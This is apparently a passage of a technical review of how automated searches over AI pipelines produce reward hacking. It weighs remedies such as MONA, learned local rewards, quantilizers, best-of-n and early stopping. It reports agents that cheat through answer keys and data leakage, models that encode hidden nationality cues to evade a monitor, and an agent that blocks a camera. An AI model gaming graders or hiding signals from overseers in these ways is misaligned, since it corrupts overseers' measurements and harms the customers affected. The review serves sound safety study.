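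Model judges classified 60.2% of runs as reward hacking without the rule and 54.0% with it. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no real difference. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs where both judges agreed they had cheated, so ignorance doesn't explain the result.

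The evaluator was read-only throughout, but this didn't prevent the shortcut, which was in the data. Putting all of each user's or device's data in either the training set or the test set would have removed it. These were synthetic tasks for single agents, and newer models may follow such rules better, but a proposer in a pipeline search has much the same incentive to break them.

Enforcement worked better in Wahi's production system. Agents with file access found stored answer keys and passed all 47 cases in a contract-review test. In a clean workspace without tools, the same agent setup passed 68.1%. The later design gives the model that drafts patches no tools, and a mechanical rejection overrides the model reviewer's approval. In general, Wahi advises removing a degree of freedom instead of requesting a behavior.

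The written rules can also differ from the enforced ones. Wahi's written instructions allowed four edits and three examples per patch, but the mechanical check accepted at most two edits and one example, so an optimizer could follow its instructions exactly and still have its patch rejected.

### The case for searching all of code

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) argue in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* that limits set by hand exclude good designs. Learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning, and they expect the same for agents. A search that can change only prompts, for example, cannot find a better workflow. Because code can express any workflow, they had a model write complete agents in code, test them and build on an archive of earlier attempts.

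Their agents scored 53.4% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 30.6% for a prompt optimizer, and 79.4 compared with 69.1 on reading comprehension. On science and general knowledge they led by two points or less, so how much performance a narrow search loses depends heavily on the task. In a separate test on visual puzzles, the best design combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12 that had not scored highly at first. A list of modules approved in advance might well have left them out.

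Lee and colleagues make a further argument in *Meta-Harness*. If the search leaves diagnosis and design to a coding agent, it should improve automatically as coding agents do, whereas search rules written by hand stay as they are. Their loop has little structure:

1. The agent searches a folder that holds the code, scores and full run records of every earlier candidate. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round.
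2. It works out why earlier harnesses failed and writes new ones, choosing freely between a small fix and a complete rewrite.
3. The system checks that each new harness has the required interface and runs it on the search tasks.
4. It adds the results to the folder, and the agent begins again.

Besides the text classification gains already described, the chosen harness averaged 73.1% on nine datasets that the search had not used, compared with 70.2% for the best hand-designed alternative. On 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems, a method the search found for retrieving solved examples raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which the search had not used. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 computer-terminal tasks, the harness scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for the better of the two human-built harnesses the search started from. This last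 comparison is weaker because the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks, although the researchers checked the code for task-specific text.

These results are good evidence for the system as a whole, but not for leaving the design space unrestricted. When Lee and colleagues showed the agent only code and scores, without the run records, its best classification harness reached 41.3% on the search tasks, within the 40.2% to 45.6% range of the best results from rival optimizers. With the records, its best harness reached 56.7%. The agent could write any code in both conditions, so most of its advantage came from better information, which a restricted search could use too.

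*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, which supports limits, acknowledges that its list of editable components can exclude useful but more invasive changes. Supporters of open search still restrict what the code can do. Hu and colleagues ran their generated code in isolated containers and inspected it by hand, and Lee and colleagues kept test results from the proposer. A company could combine the two approaches by letting the search write any code but running that code under permissions the search can't change. Those permissions would protect the answer keys and the sending address, but not the position of the link.

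It would also not rule out parts that are harmful in combination. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points out that the units a search edits don't necessarily match the units that matter for safety. For example, the memory of reopened tickets and the drafter that consults it could both be on the approved list and still do harm together.

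## Tuning each module to its own specification

A search with restrictions on what it may edit still uses the whole-pipeline score to choose which edits to keep. A more thorough change is to remove that score from tuning and judge each module only by its local specification.

### The case for supervising the process

In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) of Ought, which builds an AI research assistant, made the general case for building a system from steps that people understand and giving feedback on each step, rather than optimizing the system end to end on its final results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

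Process feedback is available even when outcomes aren't, as with the effects of a policy over several decades. Training on it is also safer. If compromising a sensor raises the score more easily than doing the job, a strong enough optimizer will eventually compromise the sensor. Training that never uses the outcome measure doesn't reward a system for gaming it.

Joint tuning can also stop a module from doing the job it is named for. The game-playing system MuZero has a network that serves as its model of the world, but because all its networks were trained together to win games, that network need not represent the world in a way a person could recognize. Similarly, a checker tuned to get tickets closed may not actually check anything.

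For the ticket service, local specifications might look like this:

| Module | Scored on | How it could pass and still fail the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Whether support staff find the pages relevant | Relevant pages that are out of date |
| Drafter | Whether the reply answers the question and agrees with the pages | A correct reply in a discouraging tone |
| Checker | Agreement with staff verdicts on labeled drafts | Missing a kind of violation absent from the labels |
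| Sender | Whether the approved text arrives complete and on time | Prompt delivery from an address that rejects replies |

The company scores the sender on correct delivery, never on whether tickets are reopened. The sender's specification omits the return address, so a version that blocks replies would pass. However, that version would score no higher than an ordinary one, so the search would pick it only by chance. Likewise, the drafter would earn no reward for using a memory of reopened tickets to discourage customers.

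Evidence from mathematics suggests that feedback on each step, called process feedback, improves how a system works more than it improves final scores. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that feedback on outcomes alone produced wrong final answers at a rate similar to process feedback, with less labeling. Getting the reasoning steps right required process feedback or a reward model that imitated it. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia et al., 2025) proved that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from process feedback.

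### Looking one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a method for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded actions more likely. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training works as follows:

1. The agent takes a step.
2. An overseer judges how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without observing what it leads to.
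3. Training reinforces the step according to this approval and any immediate reward.
4. The agent takes the next step, and no later reward counts toward the earlier one.

For the first of n steps, the two methods maximize

ordinary training: r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

MONA: r₁ + A₁

where r is the reward at each step and A is the overseer's approval. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but foresight has to come from the overseer, so training favors plans whose steps each make sense to the overseer. The target is multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps earn a high reward together that neither could earn alone.

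Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods in three environments, giving both the same rewards and changing only how far back those rewards counted.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote up to ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automated judge scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very simple tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on thorough hidden tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

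In the second, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based on the rewritten text. The data were rigged so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA reached about the best score possible without using nationality, which was lower than the score from ordinary training.

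The third was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two boxes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original project's released data that ordinary training produced this hack in 91.5% of cases, while MONA produced it in none and produced the intended behavior in 99.9%.

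MONA always earned less measured reward, though in the programming task the true quality of its results improved. Its larger potential drawback is that it could miss good strategies that no overseer would recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by AlphaGo, a Go program, that looked like a blunder to experts until the game was over. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring and fixing problems is usually enough.

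Models given ordinary training also received the step-by-step rewards, and they still learned to hack. A company that adds local checks to a whole-pipeline score therefore shouldn't expect the checks to remove the incentive for joint exploits. The hack also returned under MONA when approval depended on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval of each summary on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from it, and the summarizer learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy.

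Approval that doesn't depend on outcomes is harder to provide. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a trained classifier and saw no hacking in the best run, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These were short pilot runs, so more training might close much of the gap.

Applying MONA to a pipeline search requires some extrapolation, because the experiments trained single models rather than editing prompts and code. Farquhar and colleagues did try an auction with two agents, expecting ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, even encoding their spending limits in their opening bids, but went back to competing, so MONA had no collusion to prevent. In the ticket service, the natural version of MONA would score a new drafter prompt on an overseer's opinion of the drafts before any customer saw them. A single discouraging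 sentence that the overseer liked would still get through, because MONA doesn't address exploits that need only one step.

### Local rewards learned from the outcome

Writing good specifications takes work, and modules that satisfy them may still fit together badly. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, instead learn a local reward for each module from the performance of the whole system:

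1. Run the pipeline up to one module and sample two different outputs from it.
2. Run the rest of the pipeline several times on each output and average the final scores.
3. Train that module's reward model to prefer the output with the higher average.
4. Tune the module to raise its local reward.
5. Keep the change only if the whole pipeline's score rises on a small validation set, then update the reward models to fit the changed pipeline.

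Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems tested. On average, it scored 11.92% higher in relative terms than the best rival method on each system. It raised a question-answering system's score from 33.8 to 50.5, while DSPy reached 44.9. On product recommendation, it raised accuracy from 21.2% to 24.2%, while DSPy lowered it to 18.2%. Optimas needed about as many full system runs as the rival methods.

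These gains are real, but a local reward learned this way predicts the outcome. Wu and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, maximizing a module's local reward and maximizing the global reward through that module have the same solution. In one of their examples, a question-answering system was graded on word overlap with a reference answer, so the local reward learned to favor short answers, and the optimized prompt then included an instruction to keep answers short. In the ticket service, the sender's local reward would learn to favor an address that rejects replies, because that keeps tickets closed. Farquhar and colleagues found that the hack returns when approval is built from simulated outcomes, and Optimas builds its rewards in much the same way.

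Optimas brings back only part of the outcome signal because it changes one module at a time. Under its assumptions, it stops when no change to a single module would raise the score. An exploit that needs two simultaneous edits, each useless alone, could therefore stay out of reach, but blocking replies takes only one edit and could still be found. The reward models are also imperfect, ranking pairs of outputs correctly 78% of the time on average.

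Much of the 2026 work on rewards for individual agents derives those rewards from the outcome of the whole system. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) credits each agent with the change in the joint outcome when its contribution is removed. *AEL* (2026) gives equal weight to the global outcome and each module's credit. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, proved that signals based on each agent's contribution keep the gradient of the whole system, so their only possible advantage is less noise. A company that wants local scores to prevent joint exploits should therefore check whether those scores are derived from the joint outcome. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is closer to a local specification, because it attaches a typed contract to each step and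 assigns errors by step.

### Modules that pass alone and fail together

Suppose the drafter writes thorough, accurate replies, and the sender puts the reopening link after the text. Both modules meet their specifications, but the replies are so long that customers never scroll down to the link.

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* illustrates the problem with two updates to a bank assistant. One adds Bob to a group that may access stored accounts, and the other stores a new account in memory. Each update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account. The researchers tuned memory, prompts, skills and tools with existing optimizers and examined pairs of updates in which each update was safe and useful alone. On one benchmark, 22 of 157 such pairs failed together. On another benchmark with a much broader mix of tasks, 19 of 1,243 did. They also found 18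 sets of three updates that failed even though every pair within them was safe.

Estimates for larger collections are rougher. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) scanned 211,575 pairs of individually safe add-ons for agents, looking for combinations such as an add-on that reads files and another that sends data over the network. The scanner flagged 22.25% of pairs, but human reviewers judged only about 18% of the flags valid, which suggests a true rate nearer 4%.

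Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Three components with ten stored items each have 1,300 cross-component combinations, and one more item adds another 120. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* proposes checking combinations only when a run activates them. This cut the failure rate to at most 1.27% and required checking between a fifth and a third of the agent's actions.

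Better specifications can catch some of these failures in advance. An assume-guarantee contract states what a module needs from its surroundings and what it must do in return. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that assumes a policy service supplies valid authorization, and guarantees to issue refunds only within the authorized limit. The drafter's contract could similarly assume that the sender puts the reopening link above the reply.

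But somebody has to think of the assumption, and *OSFoundry* (2026), which uses such contracts to build operating systems, warns that studying a module alone can miss assumptions made elsewhere. Formal results also depend on how separate the modules are. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026), contracts combine safely only if they cover different events. The drafter and the sender don't meet that condition because they both shape the same email.

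Still, local tuning produces such combinations only by accident, whereas a whole-pipeline search would select for them. Testing the assembled pipeline can catch many of these accidents, provided the company uses the test to reject bad combinations rather than to pick the highest-scoring pipeline.

### Specifications are also proxies

A module tuned to its own specification can learn to exploit it. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied research agents whose training rewarded correctly formatted tool calls and correct answers. Some agents learned to call tools without using the results, so their reasoning and answers stayed the same even when the retrieved evidence changed. The paper proposes requiring agents to cite the evidence at each step and rewarding them for responding when it changes. Similarly, *VeriGate* (2026) describes how a system trained directly on scores from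 a learned model that grades reasoning steps can exploit that model's flaws.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, objects that a black box still produces each supervised step, so training on an overseer's approval rewards steps that look better than they are. Byrnes accepts that this is much less dangerous than rewarding an AI for gaining power unnoticed. He is more worried that the restriction could leave an advanced AI unable to do anything significant. That worry depends on a particular view of how future AI will work, and Byrnes says it may not apply to language models.

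Local exploits in a pipeline are easier to find than system-wide ones. Staff can compare the checker's verdicts with their own on fresh drafts in an afternoon, without waiting a week to see which tickets reopen. This advantage shrinks as specifications become vaguer. A specification such as "writes a helpful reply" would need a grader much like the one that Wahi's optimizer exploited through vocabulary.

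### Who revises the specifications

If every module meets its specification and customers still reopen their tickets, the company will study the failures and rewrite a specification. It is then searching over specifications and scoring them by the outcome.

This outer loop is much slower. A company that revises its specifications monthly makes 12 choices a year, while the automated search in the earlier example compared 1,000 candidates. Each revision also has to be written down, and few managers would approve "make the link hard to find". But a subtler revision could get through. If tickets reopened less often in months when replies had long, warm closings, someone might add such closings to the drafter's specification without knowing why they worked.

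The company will also be tempted to speed up the loop. A commenter on Stuhlmüller and Byun's essay doubted that maintainers would keep roles separate when they could raise the final metric by tuning the system end to end. Stuhlmüller and Byun also expect that pressure, and note that end-to-end systems have already replaced structured ones in computer vision and language processing. The commenter thought modules might survive because sharing one general-purpose module across many products is cheaper than training a new one for each.

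As a compromise, *Roles with Rails* (Ge and Guo, 2026) lets an optimizer add and remove agents, but keeps an edit only if it preserves five structural contracts and raises the task score. One contract reserves a place for a validator where the system uses one. With two of three models, this method beat the best alternative by 1.5 and 5.5 points on average, and with the third it fell 0.7 points short. The contracts prevent the optimizer from deleting a required validator but not from choosing a lax one, because it still chooses between candidates by task score.

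A company could go further and have a language model rewrite the specifications, keeping whichever version closes the most tickets. The modules would still nominally have separate jobs, but the company would be choosing those jobs by the number of tickets closed, the score that local specifications were meant to keep out of the tuning.

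## Choosing at random among good candidates instead of taking the best

A company that keeps scoring whole pipelines can still change how it chooses among them. In the ticket service, only 1% of the candidates were exploits, but the search picked one every time because it always took the top score.

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a milder alternative to a maximizer. It ranks options by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, which is the spread of options one would get without selecting for expected utility. At q = 1 it samples from the whole base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

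Taylor was thinking of powerful AI systems that choose actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system designed to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. A quantilizer's base distribution for this task might be the actions a human would take, weighted by likelihood. Few human traders would try to crash the market, and a quantilizer can't make a rare action very common.

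### Why expected harm can rise only so far

Let D(c) be the probability of candidate c under the base distribution and Q(c) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer drops everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest so that the probabilities again sum to 1. No candidate therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(c) ≤ D(c)/q

Now let h(c) be any measure of harm that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(c) and adding up over all candidates gives

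Σ Q(c)·h(c) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(c)·h(c)

The left side is the expected harm from the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected harm from a random draw from the base distribution. The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of a random draw, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times.

The proof doesn't depend on what the harm is, so the bound covers even harms that nobody thought to measure, such as the hidden reopening link and the discouraging tone. A penalty for side effects would miss these. Taylor also proved that if no candidate may become more than 1/q times as likely, the way to get the highest expected score is to raise the best-scoring candidates to that limit and drop the others, which is what a quantilizer does.

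Suppose the 1,000 versions of the ticket service are equally likely under the base distribution. The top tenth contains 100 candidates, 10 of which are exploits, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks an exploit 10% of the time. This is the highest risk the bound allows, because the exploits have the highest scores. At q = 0.2 the risk is 5%, and at q = 0.01 it is 100%.

Demski and Garrabrant start from the acceptable risk and derive q from it. If 1% of base candidates are harmful and the company accepts a 5% risk, q should be 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. But they warn that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. A team that lowered q from 0.2 to 0.01 would probably see its scores rise at every step.

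### What the bound needs

The base distribution must be safe on average. If 20% of ordinary candidates were harmful, a 0.1-quantilizer could pick a harmful one every time without violating the bound.

The guarantee also rests on the restrictive assumption that harm is never negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true performance into the measured score and an unmeasured remainder. If the remainder can be a large benefit as well as a large harm, the two may cancel out across the base distribution, and the top tenth by score may contain only the harmful cases. Carey proves that a quantilizer has no performance guarantee when the remainder is unlimited in both directions. When the remainder has a floor but no ceiling, either copying the base distribution or maximizing the score gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

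The bound covers only a single choice. If the company draws a fresh set of candidates every month and quantilizes each set at q = 0.1, the chance of at least one exploit within a year is about 72%, compared with 11% for random picks. Expected total harm is still at most 10 times the base level if the monthly harms add up, but the increase can be larger for an exploit built up over several rounds. Suppose an exploit needs three edits in a row, each found in 1% of that round's proposals. Random selection would produce all three once in a million attempts. If each edit also scores in the top 10%, a 0.1-quantilizer would produce all three once in a thousand attempts, or 1,000 times as often.

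Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and most pipeline optimizers resemble such games because each round starts from the previous winner. A company that wants the quantilizer's bound should therefore choose at random among good candidates only once, when the candidates are complete, and avoid selecting on the score before then.

The rule also doesn't limit what the chosen pipeline does. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it builds other agents. A pipeline picked at random could contain a step that drafts 100 replies and sends the one most likely to keep the ticket closed. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid handing decisions to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under the base distribution. That answer helps less with pipelines, where drafting several replies and sending the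 best is a fairly ordinary design. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it studies.

### Drawing a few and keeping the best

Best-of-n, a simpler way to limit selection, draws n candidates from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. In the ticket service, it picks an exploit whenever at least one draw is an exploit. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for n = 10 and 63% for n = 100.

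The first figure nearly matches the 0.1-quantilizer because the chance that a given candidate is among n draws is at most n times its base probability, so best-of-n can't multiply expected harm by more than n. But for the same limit on harm, the quantilizer gets higher scores. On average, a random pick from the top 10% outscores 95% of the base distribution, while the best of 10 draws outscores about 91%.

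Some variants soften the choice. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study two of them for choosing among a model's responses:

- **Soft best-of-n** draws n responses and picks each with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every response has an equal chance, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.
- **Best-of-Poisson** draws a random number of responses, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and keeps the best. It needs only one setting. When scores are uniform, it comes very close to the rule that gives the highest average score for a given departure from the base distribution.

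In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and quality among the top scorers. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft selection with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a second experiment, they trained small reward models to imitate a larger one that stood in for true quality. When heavier selection lowered quality, the right λ kept quality at its peak. The best setting was λ = 0, meaning no selection, when the small model always disagreed with the larger one. Their method for finding λ, HedgeTune, needs some true scores, so it is a way of deciding when to stop.

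Soft selection's chance of picking an exploit depends on how far the exploit outscores the ordinary candidates, whereas a quantilizer uses only the candidates' rank. If all 990 ordinary versions of the ticket service score 0.80 and the 10 exploits score 0.93, soft selection over all 1,000 picks an exploit about 4% of the time at λ = 10 and 87% at λ = 50. A company that tuned λ on exploits with small leads would get little protection from one with a very large lead.

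### Limiting distance from the base

Another way to measure how hard a rule selects is the KL divergence of its choices from the base distribution. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that for best-of-n this divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 3.6 for n = 100. It grows slowly, so even heavy selection can look like a modest change.

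Wahi's limit on how much the gap between score and quality can grow applies to selection as well as to edits. The limit is M·√(d/2), where M is the range of the grader's errors and d is the divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of d means that at most √(d/2) of the total probability has moved, and moving that much probability changes the average error by at most M·√(d/2).

For scores from 0 to 1, where M can be 2, the bound is 0.62 for the best of two draws and 1.13 for the best of four. The gap can't exceed 1, so with four or more draws the bound gives no protection, even if the grader started out accurate on average. The cap on individual probabilities is much more useful for rare exploits. If exploits make up 1% of the base distribution, the best of four draws has at most a 4% chance of being one.

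Wahi's five-output model also allows a comparison of selection rules. The outputs have base probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, and true qualities of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. One grader overrates the two rarest outputs, the other the commonest. Wahi didn't include a quantilizer, but the published numbers are enough to work out what one would do:

| Selection rule | True quality, grader overrates rare outputs | True quality, grader overrates the commonest output |
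|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Best of 10 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Best of 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Random pick from top 20% | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Random pick from top 10% | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Random pick from top 1% | 0.25 | 0.00 |

With the first grader, mild selection more than doubles quality, but heavy selection loses that gain. With the second, every selection rule in the table gives lower quality than no selection, and even taking the better of two draws lowers it to 0.18.

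### When rare errors are enormous

A divergence limit can also fail when exploits are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with heavy tails, where extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. It proves that if the score is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, then for any target average score and any divergence limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

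Suppose a score exceeds 1,000 once in a billion draws. A policy that raises this chance to one in a thousand adds about 1 to the average score, but its divergence is only about 0.013, far below the limit of 0.19 for the best of two draws. True quality hardly changes, since 99.9% of the outputs are like those from before. Yet the policy makes the extreme event a million times as likely, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer could make it at most 10 times as likely.

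A quantilizer may still achieve little. Kwa and colleagues also considered keeping only options that score above a cutoff and steadily raising that cutoff. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the remaining options falls back to the base average, because they passed the cutoff through large errors. If the error is independent and light-tailed, average quality keeps rising with the cutoff, provided quality has no upper limit.

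The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text also found nothing extreme enough to cause the problem. But earlier experiments had found that optimizing against reward models lowers quality anyway. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and quality aren't independent. Error and quality aren't independent in the ticket service either, because the hidden link gets its high score by harming the customer.

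A bounded score removes the heavy tail, which is another reason to use the share of tickets that stay closed rather than a raw count, but it doesn't remove the dependence.

### Experiments with faulty rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, analyzed agents that sometimes see the wrong reward. One of their examples is a house robot that finds its reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and always shows the maximum. Their quantilizing agent explores every state, then picks at random among those whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. If a share p of the states is corrupt, its average shortfall from the best possible reward is at most

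1 − (1 − √p)²

on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt, while ordinary agents can lose nearly everything under the same conditions. The result assumes that good states are plentiful and that the agent can stay wherever it likes.

They then ran a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four good tiles with a true reward of 0.9. With four good tiles, a standard learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92, but its true average was less than 0.01. The quantilizing agents observed about the same reward, but their true averages were between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one good tile, the best quantilizing agent had a true average of 0.38. Results varied widely between runs because an agent that settles on the corrupt tile gets almost no true reward. A company that picks one pipeline for all its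 customers takes a similar risk.

Other kinds of randomness did worse. An agent using softmax, which favors actions in proportion to the exponential of their estimated value, earned only 0.11 with four good tiles. To explain this, Everitt and colleagues give an example where many actions lead to the corrupt state and only one leads to the good state. Softmax randomizes over actions, so the agent nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while a quantilizer that chooses between the two states reaches the good one half the time.

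The same difficulty affects a quantilizer that samples whole strategies, because many high-scoring strategies may get their reward from one corrupt state. In a pipeline search, the top tenth might consist of 100 rewordings of the same hidden link. Everitt and colleagues solve this by ensuring that the strategies in the draw get their reward from different states, but they say their general version is unsuitable for practical use. A company could try a rough equivalent, grouping candidates by how they raise the score and choosing a group first, but it would have to understand the candidates well enough to group them.

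Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. The proxies were deliberately flawed. The hopping robot's proxy, for example, was how far it leaned forward, and an agent that maximized it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizing agents on all three tasks. But compared with an agent that only imitated the human demonstrations, they did clearly better only on hopping, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task with a theoretical guarantee.

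The method may explain some of this, because Carey had to train networks to imitate the best demonstrations, and they did so imperfectly. A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Pipeline selection avoids that problem, since a company can draw complete candidates, score them and pick one with a random number generator. But the comparison with imitation still suggests that choosing at random among high scorers may be no better than choosing without the score.

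### Aiming for good enough

Everitt and colleagues' agent uses a threshold instead of a fixed fraction, so it is similar to aspiration-based choice, in which a company sets a target and accepts any candidate that meets it. Aspiration-based choice is a form of satisficing, the older idea that Taylor's rule was meant to make precise.

A target is easier to explain to a manager than a quantile, but it doesn't cap how much more likely an exploit becomes. Many legitimate candidates may qualify if the company asks for 80% of tickets to stay closed, but if it asks for 92% and only exploits reach that, a random choice among the qualifiers always picks an exploit. The company could also set an upper limit, because a result far better than expected is suspicious. A band from 0.80 to 0.88 would exclude a candidate that hides the link and scores 0.93, but not one that hides it from only half the customers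 and scores 0.86.

### When a coding agent proposes the candidates

None of these experiments selected whole pipelines, so applying the rule to pipelines is an extrapolation. The hardest part is choosing the base distribution. Human behavior was a natural choice for Taylor's purposes, but in a pipeline search the candidates usually come from a language model that is given the results of earlier rounds.

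Such a model can learn to propose exploits, and randomizing the final choice can't undo that. Suppose it learns that tickets stay closed when the link is hard to find, and a fifth of its next 1,000 candidates hide the link. The top tenth could then consist entirely of exploits, in which case any random choice from it would be an exploit.

The coding agents that Prasad and colleagues tested suggest how unsafe a base distribution can be. If candidates cheated as often as those agents did without a validity rule, a quantilizer would have no useful guarantee for any q below about 0.6. Cheating may be much less common on tasks without planted shortcuts.

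A company could get a cleaner base distribution by drawing every candidate from the same starting pipeline and instructions before giving the model any scores. This would probably make the search much less effective, since the harness search by Lee and colleagues lost most of its advantage when the proposer had scores but no run records.

The company would still need to know how often candidates from its base distribution are harmful. If reviewers examined 300 random candidates and found no exploits, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. A 0.1-quantilizer would then have at most about a 10% chance of choosing an exploit. However, reviewers who could reliably recognize exploits could instead inspect the top scorer and reject it if it contained one. Random choice is most useful against harms that reviewers would miss, but they can't estimate the base rate of those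 harms by examining a sample, so they can't calculate the bound.

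## Stopping the search before score and quality part

A company that can't calculate the bound for random choice can still pick the top-scoring candidate and stop the search earlier. As with best-of-n, trying fewer candidates gives the search fewer chances to come across the hidden link.

The case for stopping early rests on a pattern seen in model training, where true quality rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute the fall to strong optimization, which leads to outputs that were rare in the grader's training data. This explanation is similar to the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

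In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer medical questions, using a cheap model as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much also graded answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but a constant bias would shift all its scores equally, so it could not explain the decline.

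As a remedy, Yang and colleagues left out a random part of the grading criteria at each step. On medical questions, this reduced the later decline but barely changed the peak, so a team that stopped near step 240 would have done about as well without it.

### The curve for best-of-n

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the pattern carefully for language models. Human judgments were too expensive, so a large reward model stood in for true quality. They trained other reward models on its verdicts and used these as proxies to pick the best of n responses. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the unselected responses, the average gain in true quality followed

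quality = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly overoptimization cancels the gain. The slope is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment up to n = 60,000.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which means a divergence of 4. Setting log n − (n − 1)/n equal to 4 gives about 147 candidates.

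| Candidates | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The curve is fairly flat around its peak, so in this example a company wouldn't need to stop exactly there. But it can't use a stopping point from one kind of search for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve quality and to overoptimize. A coding agent that reads earlier results before proposing new candidates differs from both methods.

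### Longer searches over code

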